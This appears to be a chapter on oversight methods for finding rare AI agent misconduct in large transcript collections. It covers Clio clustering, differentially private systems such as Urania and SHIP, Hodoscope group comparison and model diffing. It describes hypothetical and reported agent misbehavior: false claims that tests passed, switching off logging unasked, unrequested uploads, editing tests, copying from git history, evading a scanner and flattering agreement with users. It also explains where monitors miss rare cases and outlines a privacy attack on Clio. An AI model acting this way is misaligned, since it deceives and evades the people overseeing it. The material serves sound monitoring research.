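With prototypes and outlier scores, people still have to read individual transcripts. Clustering can replace most of that reading with short descriptions of groups, and it can also hide users' messages from reviewers. Anthropic built Clio to do both. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works and the results of running it on conversations with the chatbot Claude.

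### From conversations to a map

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. A small language model produces others, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is, or an answer of at most two sentences to the question "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

Clio then turns one of the written facets into embeddings of 768 numbers and groups them with k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each item to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters almost stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between items and their centers. Unlike HDBSCAN, k-means puts every item in a cluster, so it never labels an isolated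 transcript as noise.

Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means works surprisingly well, even though types of conversation blend into one another instead of forming separate groups. They keep their values of k secret because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed by not forming its own cluster.

Next, a larger model names and describes each cluster after reading 50 summaries drawn at random from it and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it. The model then builds a hierarchy by proposing broader categories, merging duplicates and assigning each cluster to a category. An analyst can start from a few dozen top-level categories and work down to thousands of clusters, or browse a two-dimensional map colored by a facet such as the share of refusals.

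Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, of which $45 is for extracting facets. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation, but agent runs can be far longer. If the million transcripts in the example corpus averaged 100,000 tokens, reading them at the same price would cost about $25,000.

### Four layers of privacy

Clio has four layers of protection:

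1. The model that summarizes conversations has instructions to leave out private information and proper nouns.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes clusters has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was 98% accurate on a separate test set of 1,237 examples.

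These protections also remove evidence. Clio's summaries, like Hodoscope's, would probably omit the outside address in behavior C, and the minimum cluster sizes would delete any group that contained only C.

### Accuracy on common topics

Anthropic staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failure was in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Staff also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

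Tamkin and colleagues then tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It grouped 19,476 ordinary conversations into small clusters and assigned each cluster to one of 20 known categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. For 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, Clio's accuracy was 84%. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to the model's tendency to avoid harmful material, which also made the artificial conversations worse, and partly to overlap between categories.

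These are good results for measuring how people use a chatbot. But each category made up about 5% of the test data on average, which is over a thousand times the share of behavior B (disabling logging) in the example corpus. A system could miss every case of a behavior as rare as B and still score 94%.

### What Clio found in safety investigations

Unlike Anthropic's researchers, its safety staff use Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy audit, and they can trace results back to accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results.

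In one investigation, staff found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt. Staff also used Clio to find several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of the groups varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but the summaries of their conversations still clustered together.

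Clio also helped find errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated systems that flag harmful conversations. On a sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they diverged were the places to look for mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged 60% of the conversations.

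These cases are all common patterns in what users did. They are good evidence that Clio can expose coordinated misuse, but not that it can find misconduct by the AI system. The request facet covers only what the user wanted.

### Why B disappears into the clusters

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues call it "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They add that it cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

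Dividing the example corpus into clusters of about 100 transcripts would produce 10,000 clusters. Clustering by task would scatter the 40 cases of B among them. If the tasks are unrelated, there is a 92% chance that no two cases share a cluster. An account's two or three cases might land in the same cluster if its tasks are similar, but they would still be only 2% or 3% of that cluster.

The model that describes a cluster receives only 50 of the cluster's 100 summaries, so there is an even chance that a lone case of B is among them. If it is, its summary may not mention logging. Even if it does, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries and not just one or two, so the cluster will probably have a name like "Fix bugs in web applications". Turning off the minimum sizes, as the safety staff do, does not help, because the cluster is already large enough to appear.

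Concern scores work little better if the analyst looks only at cluster averages. If the case of B scores 5 and the other 99 transcripts score 1, the cluster's average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with averages below 1.75 off their chart for clarity, and a cluster of 100 would need 19 transcripts scoring 5 to reach that. Sorting clusters by their highest score would avoid the problem, but then the analyst would be finding the case by its score rather than by clustering.

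Behavior A, false reports that tests passed, is 50 times as common as B but has the same problem. Its 2,000 cases average one for every five clusters. Smaller clusters would make each case a larger share of its cluster, but they would also add descriptions to review, and the current 10,000 are already 20 times the review budget of 500.

### Grouping by what the agent did

Grouping transcripts by summaries of behavior brings the cases of B together. Clio could produce these summaries with a facet such as "What did the assistant do that the user had not requested?", and a cluster made up mostly of B could get a name such as "Switched off logging after an error".

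But k-means does not always give a small group its own cluster. Suppose the cases of B lie at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest center. Moving a center to B would reduce the total squared distance by about 40 × 0.5², or 10. Using the same center to divide a group of 50,000 routine transcripts might reduce each one's squared distance by only 0.001, but the total would fall by 50. Dividing the routine group therefore reduces the total more, and B may share a cluster with transcripts in which users asked to turn logging off. The result also depends on the starting positions. If the algorithm starts from 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts, probably none of them will be a case of B.

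The minimum sizes can also hide a cluster that contains only B. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example minimum for Clio, and B has only 40. A minimum of 20 accounts would also exclude the cluster, because the cases come from 15 accounts.

Screening the transcripts first makes a larger difference. The judge in the earlier base-rate example produced about 10,000 flags, of which 36 were true cases of B. Grouping those flags by behavior into clusters of about 55 flags each would produce roughly 180 descriptions, few enough for one person to read, and the 36 cases could make up most of one cluster. Grouping them by task would scatter the cases again. The screening step requires a description of what to flag, but it can be as broad as "anything the user did not ask for".

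### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user or take over personal decisions. The study analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12–19, 2025.

A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. It then described how Claude and the user had behaved in the flagged conversations, and Clio's method clustered those descriptions.

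| Finding | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The rarest of these findings is still 4.5 times as common as B, but it shows that a study can measure fairly rare behavior under strict privacy rules if the study starts with screening.

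The descriptions also show what the assistant did. In one cluster, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs produced 132 clusters. Flattering agreement was the most common problem in them, and outright fabrication was rare.

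Clustering also made an error in the screening obvious. Sharma and colleagues were looking for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but some clusters contained conversations that the classifier had flagged by mistake, in which users made Claude call *them* "Master".

The prevalence figures are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals cover only sampling variation. For the two kinds of actual harm, the intervals are 0.045–0.052% and 0.016–0.021%. The first screening step kept almost 90% of relevant conversations in a test, so it probably missed some cases. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that includes cases where one rating was "moderate" and the other "severe". Sharma and colleagues also think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many users never return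 to say that they followed bad advice.

Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations, so it could not follow a user whose beliefs changed over several weeks. User ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average.

### What a formal guarantee rules out

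Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following instructions, and Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this. They tested a copy of Clio, not the live system, on real public chats mixed with artificial medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and added conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the cluster's description reveal the illness. This worked for up to 65% of the targets, and the automated privacy audit missed major leaks. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

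Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and for any set of results E,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Differential privacy requires the results to be almost equally likely whether or not a particular record is present. Smaller values of its parameters, ε and δ, give more privacy. A record can be one conversation or everything from one user, and treating everything from one user as a single record protects users better.

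The guarantee itself effectively rules out finding C. If a system would never report an unrequested upload when C is absent, the probability on the right is zero, so the chance of reporting C when it is present is at most δ. With δ = 10⁻⁸, that chance is at most one in 100 million, however good the embeddings or the language model are.

B is only slightly easier to report. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a standard way to decide which groups to show. It counts the members of each group, adds random noise to the count, and shows the group only if the result exceeds

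τ = (1/ε) ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)], rounded up.

Suppose each user counts toward only one cluster. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, τ is 18, so the noisy count has to reach 19.

| Accounts in the cluster | Chance that the cluster appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.000001% |
| 10 | 0.009% |
| 15 | 1.3% |
| 18 | 27% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 25 | 99.9% |

With 15 accounts, B would appear about 1% of the time, even if the clustering separated it perfectly. Applying the definition once for each account shows that any method that never reports B when it is absent could report it at most 1.9% of the time.

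The result depends heavily on the settings. With ε = 2, the noisy count only has to reach 11, and B would almost always appear. But if ε stays at 1 and each user can count toward five clusters, the threshold rises to 90 accounts.

Differential privacy makes it hard to discover rare behavior but has little effect on tracking it once someone has described it. If "switched off logging without being asked" is on a fixed list of categories, the system can publish a noisy count for it whether or not there are any cases, so it needs no threshold. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a true count of 15 accounts would usually come out between 13 and 17. The judge that assigns transcripts to the category would probably introduce larger errors than the noise.

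### Urania and SHIP

Urania, built at Google, is a differentially private system similar to Clio. It adds noise when choosing the cluster centers and again when counting each cluster's members, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each remaining cluster, a language model assigns each sampled conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversations.

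Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. The ε values cover only choosing the cluster centers and counting keywords. Counting cluster members and building the keyword list together added about 2 to ε.

| Privacy setting | ε for centers | ε for keywords | Topic overlap |
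|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. Even the high setting has a total ε of about 5, a much weaker guarantee than the ε of 1 in the calculation for B.

The descriptions also became vaguer. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may not be on the keyword list. The list probably wouldn't include a phrase like "switched off logging" either.

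Language models that compared the two sets of descriptions preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study that describes using Urania on requests for AI-generated images, cites this preference as evidence that the method extracts meaningful insights. The preference is weak evidence that Urania would be useful in a search, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored each description separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and Liu and colleagues warn that people might notice lost details that the models overlooked.

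Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work. B would always pass the threshold of 19 if its 40 conversations were counted, provided the private clustering kept them together, but it would almost never pass if its 15 users were counted instead.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google system that starts from the analyst's questions. A language model identifies which attributes the questions involve and sorts each conversation into categories and subcategories. The system then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. When Chen and colleagues tested the systems on WildChat with ε = 1, a language model correctly answered 63.0% of factual questions using only SHIP's output and 6.0% using only Urania's.

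Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors SHIP, which they designed to answer questions of this kind, while Urania is for open-ended exploration. But Urania also did poorly on broad questions about artificial conversations, where its output supported only 17.7% of the findings in the reference answers.

SHIP also has difficulty with rare categories, because categories drawn from the data must pass a privacy threshold. It compensates by having a language model suggest more categories from general knowledge. This could help with B if the model suggests disabled logging, but not with behavior that the model doesn't suggest and the analyst hasn't thought of.

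Grouping also handles order poorly. When Chen and colleagues had SHIP record the sequence of topics in each conversation, its output contained too many short sequences and missed the longer ones. Each long sequence is rare even when its topics are common. Many agent runs would present the same problem, including the one in which OpenAI's model split up a token to get past a scanner. The misconduct in that run lay in the combination of steps.

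### Who may read the transcripts

Someone usually has to read a transcript to find out what happened in it. At Anthropic, a small number of staff may do this for purposes such as enforcing the company's rules, while other employees see only Clio's aggregate results.

One reason to keep this group small is to protect users' privacy. About a tenth of the conversations in Clio's privacy test contained identifying details, and users may discuss an illness, a divorce or their employer's plans. Tamkin and colleagues also note that reviewers may have to read distressing material, and that users may lose trust in an assistant if they feel watched. A tool for searching conversations could also be used for surveillance, and the civil society groups they consulted raised the question of government access.

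In safety work, aggregate results are only leads. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's output needs further checking before anyone acts on it, and staff investigated the underlying accounts before removing the networks Clio had found. Acting on a cluster alone could punish users placed in it by mistake. For conduct as rare as C, there may be no aggregate result to follow up.

Outside researchers have much less access. In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, run studies through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic excluded conversations from Team, Enterprise and API customers and manually reviewed every cluster before sharing it. A sample of that size from the example corpus would contain about ten cases of B, but clusters based on task would not reveal them,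 and the researchers could not open individual transcripts. Such a study can test claims about common uses but not a developer's claim that a kind of misconduct is extremely rare.

Even this limited access is disputed. An outside audit that Anthropic commissioned for the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues, whose own attack plants conversations to extract someone else's information, reply that the audit did not consider outside researchers, or people those researchers know, doing the same. They want formal guarantees instead. (Kairouz is also an author of *Urania* and *SHIP*.) Their objection is reasonable for results that anyone can download, but formal guarantees would suit an internal search for misconduct poorly, because they are meant to hide records like C.

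The two purposes can have different rules. Published statistics can carry a formal guarantee, while a few authorized people search without one and open only the transcripts that the search selects. Reading 500 transcripts out of a million exposes one conversation in 2,000. When the AI system is suspected of misconduct, the user may be the person it harmed and may want the misconduct found.

User consent could allow wider access to transcripts. The coding conversations in METR's study came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and a developer could ask users for separate permission to show transcripts to outside reviewers. However, reviewers would see only the transcripts of users who agreed. If a fifth of the accounts in the example corpus agreed, reviewers could expect about eight cases of B from three accounts, and there would be an 80% chance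 that C was not in their data.

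## Comparing one set of transcripts with another

Outlier detection and clustering usually treat the corpus as a single collection, in which rare misconduct is easy to overlook. But conduct that is rare overall may be fairly common in one part of the corpus and absent from the rest. Suppose a new model version produced 200,000 of the million transcripts in the example corpus, including all 2,000 cases of behavior A, the false reports that tests passed. Behavior A would then appear in 1% of that version's transcripts and in none of the others. A reviewer can look for whatever the new version does more often, without knowing beforehand what it is.

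Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope on this idea. They expect misconduct to vary between models because models differ in their ability and inclination to cheat. METR, for example, found much more sophisticated cheating in capable models from OpenAI's o3 onward than in earlier ones. Hodoscope summarizes the actions in the transcripts, places the summaries on a map, and compares how densely each group of transcripts fills each part of it.

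### Density differences and the reading order

For a group g and a point p on the map, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p),

where K is the number of groups, f_g(p) is the density of group g at p, and the sum runs over the other groups. It is the group's density minus the average density of the others. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group does not stand out merely because it has more actions. Hodoscope colors the map red where the chosen group is overrepresented and blue where it is underrepresented, and a reviewer clicks on points in the red areas to read the actions.

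Suppose an agent's old and new versions each took 100 actions, and each action was one of four kinds. With the kernel used earlier (1 for two actions of the same kind, 0 otherwise), the density of each kind is its share of that version's actions.

| Action | New version | Old version | Density difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files with a new tool | 20% | 5% | +0.15 | 1 |
| Switch off logging after a failure | 8% | 0% | +0.08 | 0.58 |
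| Run the tests | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Search files with the old tool | 22% | 45% | −0.23 | 0 |

Running the tests is the new version's most common action, but it has no density difference because the old version does it just as often. The largest difference comes from a harmless change of search tool.

The weights in the last column are for reviewers who want a list instead of a map. Hodoscope gives the largest positive difference a weight of 1, no difference a weight of 0.1 and the most negative difference a weight of 0, with values in between scaled proportionally. The list starts with the action that has the highest weight. Each later choice is the action with the highest score,

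score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × (distance from i to the nearest action already chosen).

This is called weighted farthest-point sampling. In the example, a search with the new tool comes first. The other 19 such searches are at the same place on the map, so their distance from it and their scores are now zero. If switching off logging is 3 units away and running the tests is 4 units away, their scores are 0.58 × 3 = 1.74 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the second action the reviewer sees is one that switches off logging. All 20 searches would come before it if the score used only the weights, and a test run would if the score used only distance.

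### Three tests on benchmark runs

Zhong and colleagues tested this reading order on three sets of agent runs. In each set, they searched a group known to contain cheating and used a fixed rule to decide which actions counted as hits.

| Test | Group searched | Compared with | Hit | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 (940 actions) | 14 other models (17,563) | Using the project's history to recover code | 17.3% |
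| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks (26,375) | GPT-5 on the original tasks (6,966) | Editing a test file | 1.1% |
| iQuest/SWE-bench | iQuest (4,006) | 4 other models (7,853) | Running "git log" or "git show" | 3.3% |

In the iQuest data, "git log" alone made up 2.0% of the actions. An earlier section gave the mean rank to first hit for Hodoscope and random reading, and the next table adds other reading orders.

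| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest/SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Weighted by the group's own density, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Selected only for spread | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned with the answers | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope required reading 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random reading did. Commit0 was an easy test, since more than one action in six was a hit. Comparing groups clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, it worked about as well to weight actions by how crowded the group's own map was around them, probably because the cheating was repetitive enough to form a dense patch. Selecting only for spread did worse than random reading on average in all three tests, although the paper reports this for only two. This method favors the edges of the map, where one-off actions lie.

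Zhong and colleagues also used the other groups for HDBSCAN, fitting its clusters to them and then ranking the searched group's actions by how weakly they belonged to any cluster. For each test, they chose the minimum cluster size that gave the best average result, which a real reviewer could not do without already knowing the answers. The best sizes were 128, 256 and 2, so no single setting would have suited all three tests. The researchers attribute the poor results to the ranking, which does not distinguish an isolated oddity from a pattern that the group repeats. A density difference is large only where the group's own density is high, so it favors the repeated pattern.

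Hodoscope's advantage over random reading shrinks after the first hit. Its first 20 actions contained an average of 5.6 hits on Commit0, against 3.3 for random reading, 1.2 against 0.2 on ImpossibleBench, and 1.3 against 0.7 on the iQuest data. The distance term is designed to move the reviewer on to other kinds of behavior, which helps with discovering a problem but is a poor way to collect every case of it.

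The tests also depend on the reviewer knowing which group to search. Someone comparing all 15 models on Commit0 would have 15 lists and would need 60 reads to cover the first four actions in each. That is still few, but it is ten times as many as random reading needed within the right group.

### Recognizing a hit

A rule can count every "git log" as cheating, but a reviewer may be unsure whether a particular one is. As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 classified one of these actions as routine until it read about the exploit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the exploit was too little known for the model to have learned about it. A person who has not heard of it could make the same mistake. The density difference provides a clue that the action alone does not, because if one model consults the project's history far more often than four others on the same benchmark, a reviewer has a reason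 to ask why.

The rules may also have missed some cheating. On ImpossibleBench, they counted only edits to test files, but agents also added special cases to their code to pass particular tests. The first true case may therefore have come earlier than the table shows.

Hodoscope's developers tried it themselves. Each discovery, including the different kinds of cheating on ImpossibleBench, took them less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. This is encouraging, but they are experts on this kind of cheating, and nobody has yet measured how other reviewers would do. Their blog post, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, explains that they still leave the final judgment to people because language-model monitors frequently accepted cheating agents' sophisticated justifications.

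### The flaw in Commit0

Two of the three tests rediscovered known problems, but the flaw in Commit0 was new. When Zhong and colleagues compared all the models, they noticed a cluster of actions on the project's history that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5. They read some of these actions and discovered the copying.

The fix that cut MiniMax-M2.5's score from 50.0% to 18.8% also raised its runtime from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as one would expect if the model now had to write the code itself. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All these scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have failed five more tasks after the fix and the others two more each, and a drop of two could be partly chance.

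Several models had therefore exploited the flaw, but the comparison still revealed it because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it more often. If all 15 models had copied equally often, the density difference would have been close to zero. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the method requires a meaningful comparison group and may fail when only a few runs contain misbehavior.

### Behaviors A, B and C

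Benchmark runs are unusually easy to compare because every model gets the same or similar tasks, while deployed agents get different ones. Misconduct may also be far rarer in deployment than on ImpossibleBench, where it made up 1.1% of actions.

Behavior A is common enough for a comparison of the two versions to work if it occurs more often in one than in the other. If all the cases come from the new version, even 500 randomly chosen transcripts from that version have a 99% chance of including one, compared with 63% for 500 from the whole corpus. But the comparison would have to use summaries of whole transcripts that list unsupported claims, because a false report can't be identified from a single action. If both versions make false reports equally often, the analyst needs to compare other groups, such as agents that can run tests and agents that cannot.

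Behavior B, disabling logging, would probably be invisible on the map. Suppose all 40 cases come from the new version, whose 200,000 transcripts contain ten million actions. Hodoscope sets the width of its kernel at

h = 1.06 × σ × n^(−1/5),

where σ is the smaller of the map's horizontal and vertical standard deviations and n is the number of actions. On an evenly filled map, a kernel of this width averages over about 9,300 of the new version's actions. Forty cases of B would raise the density there by only 0.4%, and harmless changes between the versions would easily produce larger differences.

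The analyst could instead cluster summaries of behavior using the original embeddings, then count how many accounts in each cluster used each version. Counting accounts is safer than counting transcripts because one customer's repeated requests are not independent evidence. If 20% of accounts use the new version and the version makes no difference, the chance that all 15 accounts in B's cluster use it is 0.2¹⁵, or about 1 in 30 billion. Even after correcting for 10,000 clusters, a cluster of eight accounts that all use the new version would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This works only if the clustering separates B from similar actions, which k-means may not do. Many harmless clusters would also pass the test, since two versions of a model differ in many ways, and a person would have to read examples from each cluster that passed.

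Behavior C, the unrequested upload, appears only once, which is not enough to show a difference between the groups. Even if the behavior were equally common in both, there would be a 20% chance of that one case falling in the new version's transcripts.

### Choosing groups in deployment

The choice of groups determines which misconduct can stand out, and also which harmless differences will compete with it.

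| Comparison | Misconduct it could expose | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| New and old model version | Habits learned in the latest training | Users trying new kinds of task |
| One week and earlier weeks | Effects of a changed system prompt or tool | Holidays, news, a large new customer |
| Types of customer | Conduct that certain instructions provoke | Nearly all of the tasks |
| With and without a tool | Misuse of that tool | Tasks that require the tool |

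A comparison between versions could expose misconduct such as calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. But if the customer with 30,000 Braille sessions had arrived in the same week as a new version, those sessions would have made up 15% of the version's 200,000 transcripts and probably produced the brightest red patch on the map.

A change in users can also make a known kind of misconduct seem to increase. Suppose both versions falsely report passing tests in 1% of coding runs and never in other work. If coding grows from 10% to 30% of traffic when the new version comes out, the overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, although the model's conduct has not changed. Comparing coding runs only with other coding runs would remove the false increase. Better still, a developer can assign users to the two versions at random for a time, so that both groups bring similar tasks.

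The replays by Williams and colleagues are another solution, because only the model changes. Their results for GPT-5.4 show how replays can separate the two explanations. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in production | GPT-5.4 in production | GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 198.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 10.6 |

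Lying about tools became about three times as common in production, and it increased nearly as much in the replay, which used the old conversations, so the change was probably in the model. Encouraging emotional reliance also became more common in production, but not in the replay. Either the conversations had changed or the replay failed to reproduce something about real use, so this increase is much weaker evidence that the model changed.

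To measure the effect of the conversations alone, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the rates. Changing the conversations changed the rates by at most a factor of about 2.5. A difference smaller than that between two versions in production could therefore come entirely from what users were asking.

Rates also vary from week to week. For a typical category of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between adjacent versions, although the largest changes were between versions. Updates to the system prompt may account for some of the variation within a deployment. It would make sense to compare two ordinary weeks of the old version before comparing it with the new one. A difference between versions that is no larger than the difference between those weeks is poor evidence that the model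 has changed.

### Stating the difference in words

A density map shows where two groups differ but leaves the reviewer to work out how, while other methods describe the difference in a sentence. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defines the task as finding a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of texts in one collection than in the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) uses language models to propose statements from a sample of both collections and then check them against the data. The analyst also gives the system a goal, which for misconduct could be "find things the agent did without being asked".

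Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use a stricter check. They give the same prompts to a model before and after a change and group the prompts by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of one difference between the two models. Another language model then scores how well new answers fit the description, without being shown which model wrote each one. The method keeps a difference only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of differences tested.

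In a test with 36 planted personalities, the method recovered the personality in every run, even without the prompts written to reveal it. However, a hidden instruction affected every answer, so these differences were not rare. A more realistic test compared a model before and after ten edits to its factual knowledge. The edited model tended to drift into unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because some edits concerned those places. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. For another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, the method found no differences on personality questions and only weak ones elsewhere, which suggests that it does not simply invent differences.

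A validated sentence can still be partly wrong. Pope and colleagues explain that the sentences often combine several differences, and that one accurate part may be enough to tell the models apart. They also warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. For example, if behavior B occurs only in the new version, at a rate of 1 in 5,000, a sample of 20 transcripts has a 0.4% chance of including a case, and a model is unlikely to propose a difference that doesn't appear in the sample.

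Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting features from a sparse autoencoder in every text and subtracting one collection's frequencies from the other's. They found, for instance, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. Describing the differences this way cost between an eighth and half as much as having language models compare the answers. But they rank features by the size of the difference, so a behavior that goes from 0% to 0.02% will be near the bottom of the list.

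Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the feature method with one in which a language model lists the differences between paired answers and an algorithm clusters them. The two performed about equally well, though the language model described behavior in more general terms. They measured each proposed difference on 500 new prompts by its frequency, the share of prompts on which it appeared, and its accuracy, the share of those on which it appeared in the expected model. An earlier measure had combined the two as

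frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Their results show why the combined score is unsuitable for rare misconduct. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the finding that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, for a combined score of 0.034. The finding that its answers were shorter had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a score of 0.73. A list sorted by the combined score would put the shorter answers far above the harmful advice. Sorting by accuracy would reverse the order, although the 100% accuracy is less certain because it is based on about 17 prompts.

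Both methods missed a hidden habit in another model, which had learned to assume that its user was female. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show this. They conclude that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

### Checking the proposed differences

False findings are a serious problem when a language model both proposes a pattern and decides whether it is real. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having language models look for patterns in another model's behavior, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. With several existing methods, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false.

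They reduced this to roughly their 10% target by testing each pattern on new answers and applying the eBH procedure. Each pattern gets an e-value, which works like the winnings from a series of bets that the pattern is real, starting with $1. If the pattern is not real, the expected winnings are at most $1. With 20 patterns and a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, while five findings need at least 40 each. The guarantee holds even when patterns overlap, as they often do in transcripts. However, the procedure made 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. Their method, DISCO, recovers some of these discoveries by adjusting to the number of patterns it actually tests.

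In these experiments, researchers could always get more answers from the model. Someone with only stored logs has to reserve some of them for testing. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents investigate collections of agent transcripts. Its instructions require an agent to repeat detailed comparisons two or three times with different samples, and never to generalize from fewer than 20 transcripts. The agent may report high confidence with more than 100. These rules are reasonable for common faults, but 100 transcripts from the new version have only a 2% chance of including a case of B.

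For behavior as rare as B, the analyst would do better to set aside half of the accounts, look for differences in the other half, and test those differences on all the transcripts from the reserved accounts. About seven of B's 15 accounts would be in the reserved half. If the analyst tests 20 proposed differences, four accounts that all use the new version would be enough to rule out chance. B could therefore pass the test easily, but only if something in the half that was searched had led the analyst to propose it.

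## Having language models read every transcript

A language model judge reads the transcripts themselves instead of the numbers that clustering and group comparisons use to represent them, so it can connect an agent's claim at the end of a run with a step missing from the middle. It also reads each transcript separately, so it can notice behavior C, the single unrequested upload, even when there are no similar cases. The difficulty is deciding how to use a million verdicts when some of them are wrong.

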